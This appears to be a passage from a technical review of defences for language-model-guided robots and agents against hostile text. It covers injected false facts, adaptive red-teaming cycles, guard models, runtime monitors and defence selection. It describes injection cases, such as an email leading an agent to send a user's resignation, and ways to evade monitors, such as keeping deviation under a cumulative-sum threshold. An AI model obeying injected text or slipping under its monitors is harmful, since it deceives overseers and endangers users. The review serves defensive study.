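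The experiments used three models from 2026 in three simulators. On average, the planner adopted the attacker's goal in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, and the robot achieved it in 46% to 48%. Many plans failed during execution because an object was out of reach or an action was impossible.

The newer models were more vulnerable to false facts than to commands. In one household simulator, a plain command placed in the description changed the plans of GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus in about 6% to 7% of cases, while false facts changed them in 48% and 100% of cases, respectively.

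The team also got a humanoid robot to leave its set route and head for a computer. They typed the description of the room by hand, so the test shows that false facts can redirect the robot once they reach the planner, but not that a sign could get them to the planner.

Liu and colleagues tested no defence against false facts, but one result supports checking independent sources against each other. When they stopped keeping the false records consistent, the share of plans that adopted the attacker's goal fell from 100% to 37.5%. A second sensor that the attacker doesn't control could create such contradictions. Since the model still followed more than a third of the inconsistent descriptions, ordinary code should compare the sources where possible.

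Some signs are easy to check. In *CHAI*, a distance sensor would have detected the obstacle in front of the vehicle regardless of the sign. In the drone demonstration by Chang and colleagues, the defended model rejected a sign marking a rooftop as safe because people were on the roof. Road-closure signs are harder to check. A sensor can detect a barrier, but an attacker can put one up, and an empty street may be closed for a reason that no sensor can measure.

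An official list of closures would help, but its usefulness depends on how complete it is. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 closure signs, ten of them false, and the city's list covers 80% of real closures. If the robot ignores every sign that isn't on the list, it will ignore all ten false signs but also 198 genuine ones. It would be safer for the robot to treat a missing entry as a reason to find out more.

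### Asking a person

In that example, the robot would ask about 208 signs to catch ten false ones. An operator with one robot might accept this, but one with a large fleet would probably start approving requests without looking closely.

The robot also needs a good rule for when to ask for help. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists a method called Ask Before You Act, which requests help when the model is uncertain about its output, but gives no results for it. Uncertainty may not reliably reveal a hostile sign, because a sign that misleads the model can also make it more certain of the wrong action.

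The software could also ask whenever scene text is the reason for a change of plan. In the sorting test, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so a monitor looking for such mentions would have caught nearly all of them. This approach looks less reliable in Li and colleagues' smart-glasses tests, where several models often gave the wrong direction on the exit task without attributing it to the sign. It would be more reliable for the software to plan the route with and without the sign and ask if the difference is large.

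To give a useful answer, a remote operator needs a picture of the sign, its location, the proposed detour and any conflict with the map. Even then, the operator may be unable to tell a real closure from a false one without calling the city. The robot needs a safe place to wait in the meantime and a plan in case nobody answers.

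## Using AI to find weaknesses and update defences

A remote operator can judge a single suspicious sign but can't search for new kinds of attack before someone uses them. Developers have begun to give that work to AI in three ways, any of which may be called "adaptive defence". In a retraining cycle, an automated attacker looks for text that defeats the system, and developers train the next version on what it finds. A live monitor watches the robot during a trip and tightens the robot's limits when something looks wrong. A defence selector switches between light and heavy protection depending on how likely an attack seems.

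Nobody has published a test of any of these on a language-model navigator facing hostile text. Most of the evidence comes from software agents that read email or browse the web. One 2026 study used simulated vehicles and humanoid robots, but its attacks were programs rather than text. NavTrust leaves adaptive attackers to future work. Liu and colleagues, who developed PINA, suggest using their evaluation framework to guide defences. The framework combines distance travelled, navigation error, success and path quality into one weighted score. A developer could compute this score after each update to check whether attacks still impair navigation.

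### Retraining on the attacks that work

A retraining cycle runs roughly like this:

1. An attacker model writes hostile text for a place that an outsider could reach, such as an email or a sign.
2. The developer runs the current system on it and records whether the attack succeeds.
3. The attacker revises the text using the result.
4. The developer trains a new version on the successful attacks.
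5. The new version goes through tests on ordinary tasks and on old attacks, and then replaces the old one.
6. The attacker starts again on the new version.

A single round of adversarial training ends at step 4. The cycle continues for as long as the system is in use.

Google DeepMind has run automated attacks on successive versions of its Gemini models since early 2024. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used the results to harden Gemini 2.5. In these attacks, hostile text in an email or calendar invitation was meant to make the model send private data, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The team generated varied conversations in which the model used software tools, then used automated attacks to produce thousands of successful injections. They ran the model again with a warning in its prompt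 and trained it on the responses that ignored the injection and completed the user's task.

The table shows how often three automated attack methods succeeded when they could adapt to each model. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Where the text entered | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
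| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89.4% for Gemini 2.0 to 42.1% for Gemini 2.5. This is a drop of about 47 percentage points, not 47% as the paper states. Training almost stopped Beam Search, which produces apparently random text, but did much less against the two methods that write ordinary sentences. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack.

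Adding a warning to the prompt helped more than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded in 10.8% of cases against Gemini 2.0 in the calendar test and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, which would also hinder a user who wanted to share some. A navigation system has no equally simple rule, because its purpose is to follow directions.

OpenAI runs a similar cycle for the agent in its Atlas browser. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker on its own successes and failures. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. Outside attackers do not see that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage. In one demonstration,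 a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but a hostile email in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's account is evidence that a developer can run this cycle on a product in daily use. It doesn't show how much safer the product became, because it gives no attack success rates from before or after the update. OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved.

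By July 2026, OpenAI was training an attacker model together with the models it attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker learns by playing against a varied group of defender models. In each round, the software picks a task, a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits one. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out. The defender then continues its task, and both models learn from the outcome. The defender's reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the task.

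GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded more often than human testers had. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 their most robust model so far but say that robustness remains far from solved. The training took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Few robot makers could afford that, but they could build a navigator on GPT-5.6.

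An attacker that keeps winning in the same way has little left to teach the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that joint training tends to narrow the range of attacks, which may leave the defender weak against new ones. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing with jailbreaks of a small chatbot and measured it as

ADR(u) = Σ d(b, u) / Σ d(b, 0)

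where d(b, u) is the average difference in meaning between the attacks that the attacker writes for harmful request b after u updates. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept all of its original variety.

After 24 updates, variety was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, while the share of requests on which the first attempt succeeded had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety had first increased, to 1.41 and 1.66, so an early check would have missed the decline. Tava measured the attacker, not how well the defender coped with unfamiliar attacks, so the harm to the defence is a plausible guess. One possible remedy is GPT-Red's varied group of defenders, since the attacker can't win by exploiting the quirks of a single opponent.

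### A guard that trains against its own attacker

Developers can also retrain a guardrail without changing the agent. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *WARD* for agents that use websites. Their guard checks whether a page contains an injection, using the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot. They made two versions by training small Qwen models, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, on 177,585 labelled examples.

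They then trained the guard on hostile text aimed at the guard itself. When such text appeared in both the page and the screenshot, the larger version detected 41% of attacks before this training and all of them afterwards.

Cao and colleagues then began retraining the guard in cycles. For each website, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote hostile text, with up to five attempts per case and a memory of what had worked before. A second copy of the model rejected attempts that were too weak to mislead an agent or that strayed from the attacker's goal. Attacks that got past the guard became training data, with a target of ten per site. The researchers retrained the guard on this data and repeated the process twice with new sites.

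The researchers tested the guard on sites that were new to it and allowed the attacker ten attempts per case. For the smaller version, the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded fell from 28.75% before the cycles to 5.62% after them. For the larger version, it fell from 21.88% to 3.12%. These percentages fit a test with 160 cases, which would mean successes fell from 46 to nine and from 35 to five.

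Because the attacker program in that test had also supplied the training data, Cao and colleagues ran another test with a different attacker, built on GPT-5.1, and 1,700 text tasks such as answering questions and summarising reports. Attacks succeeded in about 3% of cases against both versions of WARD and 92% against PromptArmor, the cleaner for software agents. The comparison doesn't include a false-alarm rate for these tasks, and a guard that flagged every unfamiliar text would score even better.

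WARD also missed an attack that gave the agent no instructions. The hostile text appeared as a panel on a marketplace website and supplied false search results that matched the user's request. Cao and colleagues note that a stricter guard would catch more cases like this but would also flag more legitimate pages. A false road-closure sign poses the same difficulty for a robot.

### The attacker's next move

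A deployed robot runs a fixed version of the defence, which an attacker can study, however many times the developer has tested and updated it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences and defeated most of them with attacks adapted to each one, although almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences in their original evaluations.

In a June 2026 paper, He, Wang and colleagues give two reasons for such collapses. First, existing defences recognise particular patterns of attack but don't check whether an embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task. Second, the defences that rely on training take their examples from a handful of hand-written templates.

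Even a defence with no pattern to exploit will eventually fail if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose it stops 97% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

or about 78%. To keep this chance below 5%, the defence would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts.

Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who repeats the same failed text will probably keep failing, so the formula overestimates a careless attacker's chance of success. It also underestimates the chance for an attacker who learns from each failure. On a street, attempts take time and may attract attention, but an attacker who owns the same model of robot can practise at home and use only the text that worked. That text may then work on every robot with the same software.

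One way to answer the objection is to make adaptive attacks part of the standard test, as RoboGuard's developers did. In Shi and colleagues' work on Gemini, the attack success rate on 1,799 prompts with injections tuned on Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% with Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at this fixed test.

A good test should include the original attacks as well as those adapted to the defence. When Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods on eight defences for Gemini 2.0, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight, the original, which was tuned on the undefended model, worked better, probably because the defence gave the attacker a poor signal to learn from without making the model any safer. The test should also state how many attempts the attacker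 had, since the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the rate after fifty.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI reply differently, arguing that an imperfect defence can be worthwhile if it makes attacks expensive. A highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. This argument is stronger for fraudsters, who want a profit, than for somebody who wants to hurt a particular person and needs to succeed only once.

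The developer can also respond by adding each successful attack it finds or observes to the next round of training. OpenAI says it feeds techniques seen in real attacks into its cycle. How much this helps depends on how quickly the fix reaches the machines, and a robot is harder to update than a browser.

### Watching the robot during a trip

A live monitor can respond within seconds to a new kind of attack, because it looks for unusual behaviour instead of hostile text. The developer records ordinary trips to learn, for example, how far the robot normally strays from its planned route. During a trip, the monitor compares each step with those records. If the difference is too large or lasts too long, ordinary code reduces the robot's top speed, shortens its longest permitted move or prevents it from changing its route in response to a sign. The limits relax after a period of normal behaviour.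 If the behaviour doesn't improve, the robot goes to a safe place and calls an operator.

The cumulative sum, a standard method from industrial quality control, can detect small deviations that persist:

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − k)

z(t) is the robot's distance from its route at step t, measured in standard deviations above the usual distance, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose k is 0.5 and the alarm sounds when C exceeds 4. If z stays at 1.5, C rises by 1 at each step and the alarm sounds at the fifth. A rule that reacted only to single deviations above 3 would not raise the alarm. But an attacker who knows the settings can keep z at 0.4, and C will stay at zero.

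The monitor also needs a planned route that the attacker hasn't changed. If hostile text in the instruction sends the robot to the wrong building, the robot may drive there normally. A language model that judges the robot's behaviour could catch more, but Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of robot security that such a judge may share the planner's weaknesses.

The fallback scheduler in the drone simulation of Homaei and colleagues was a basic form of this defence, tested against falsified data.

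False alarms matter more on a moving machine than in a browser. WARD wrongly flagged between 0.20% and 0.35% of steps on harmless websites, which is very low for a guard of this kind. If a navigator's monitor had the same error rate at each of the 40 or so decisions on a VELMA route, and the errors were independent, the share of honest trips with at least one false alarm would be between

1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 8% and 1 − 0.9965⁴⁰ ≈ 13%

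Errors often cluster in a few difficult places, so the true share could be lower. Even so, pausing only delays a web agent by a few seconds, while a vehicle that brakes suddenly may cause a collision, and one that stops on a level crossing is in danger. After a first alarm, it will often be safer for a vehicle to slow down and finish the current manoeuvre than to stop.

Speed is another constraint. WARD took 2.2 to 2.5 seconds per step on a high-end graphics processor. This didn't delay the web agents it protected, because they were slower, but a car at 30 km/h travels about 20 m in that time.

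### Matching the defence to the threat

Since heavy checks are slow, a robot could save them for times when an attack seems likely. A defence selector would estimate the probability of an attack from recent alarms, the location and reports from other robots, and then choose the defence with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = p × m × H + c

where p is the probability of an attack on this trip, m is the share of attacks that the defence misses, H is the harm from a successful attack and c is the cost of running the defence.

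Suppose a light check misses 20% of attacks and its delay does 1 unit of harm, while a full check misses 5% and its delay does 4 units. If a successful attack does 100 units of harm, the light check is better until the probability of an attack, p, reaches 20%. If a successful attack does 10,000 units, because the robot could injure someone, the full check is better once p exceeds 0.2%. The choice therefore depends heavily on an estimate of harm that the developer has to supply.

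The estimate of p is an even weaker point. If it comes from the light check's alarms, attacks that the light check can't detect won't raise it or trigger the full check. A developer can reduce this problem by running the full check on a random 5% of trips. Each attack that gets past the light check then has a 4.75% chance of being detected, and the chance of catching at least one in a campaign of 50 is about 91%. On average, about 20 attacks would still get through before the first detection. An attacker could also set off alarms on purpose to keep a whole fleet in its slowest mode.

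In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend a related design but report no tests of it. Fast geometric checks would run all the time, a large model would examine the robot's behaviour less often, and signs of trouble would trigger a closer look.

### A contest between programs on simulated robots

The most closely related experiment on vehicles comes from the truck maker Isuzu's technical centre in the United States. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs to attack and defend two simulated robots, a car running the open-source driving system Autoware and a Unitree G1 humanoid. The attackers could already send messages inside the robot's software, for example to report obstacles that didn't exist. The robots didn't need a language model, so the results aren't direct evidence about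 hostile text, but they show what happens when both sides keep adapting.

In each of eight generations, one defence program faced five attacks. Each side then received the other's code and the results, and had 40 minutes (for the car) or an hour (for the humanoid) to write new versions. The programs didn't change during a run.

The car had to drive 60 m along an empty road. In the second generation, it ran out of time in all five runs. The defending agent then wrote a backup driver that could control the car directly, and in the third generation the car reached its goal every time. In the fourth, one attacker exploited a rule that disengaged the backup driver, and the car crashed. Over all 40 runs, the car reached the goal in 18, ran out of time in 16 and collided in six. The experiment had no runs with attacks and no defence, so some of the 18 successes might have happened anyway.

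In the humanoid study, the robot had to walk 3 m, and 30 of the 40 attacks stopped it when it had no defence. With the defence, it reached the goal in only 11 of 90 trials against those 30 attacks. The defence did no harm in the eight runs without an attack.

In one exchange, the defence rejected readings that showed the robot tilting by more than 0.35 radians, but false readings below that limit still made the robot fall. After the defending agent lowered the limit to 0.22 radians, the robot completed two of its next three walks under this attack. Other attacks later succeeded by staying just under other limits.

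Benaharon and colleagues conclude that the agents repaired particular failures without achieving lasting robustness. Each robot had only one series of eight generations, so the exact success rates could easily have been different in another run. The pattern of repair and renewed attack appeared on both robots, which suggests that a defence should be retested against all earlier attacks after every change.

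### Updating a machine that moves

A robot maker can't release a retrained navigator as quickly as OpenAI replaced its browser agent. Suppose the maker wants 95% confidence that an update introduces a new dangerous failure in fewer than one trip in 1,000. That takes about 3,000 test trips without such a failure, because

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Driving 3,000 ten-minute trips takes 500 hours. Simulators can run many trips at once, but navigators can do much worse in real places than in simulation, so some tests must happen on real streets. Where a vehicle's official approval covers its driving software, a retrained model may also need new approval.

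Until the update arrives, every robot in the fleet remains vulnerable to an attack that the maker already knows about. The maker can reduce the risk with temporary limits. If the attack uses signs, for example, the maker can stop robots from changing their route because of a sign, or keep them out of the affected area. A limit like this is a small change in ordinary code, so it needs much less testing than a new model, but the robots miss genuine signs while it is in place.

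Retraining can also break things that used to work. After SecAlign training, for example, an agent could no longer complete most of its office tasks. A navigator could develop a narrower fault that is harder to notice, such as ignoring the last turn in an instruction. The maker therefore needs to rerun a fixed set of ordinary routes and a library of old attacks after every update.

Benaharon and colleagues recommend such tests against past attacks, and a way to return to the previous version. A vehicle should switch software versions only when parked, and a small part of the fleet should receive the update first. Returning to the previous version restores the lost behaviour but also the weakness the update was meant to fix, so the temporary limits must be reinstated too.
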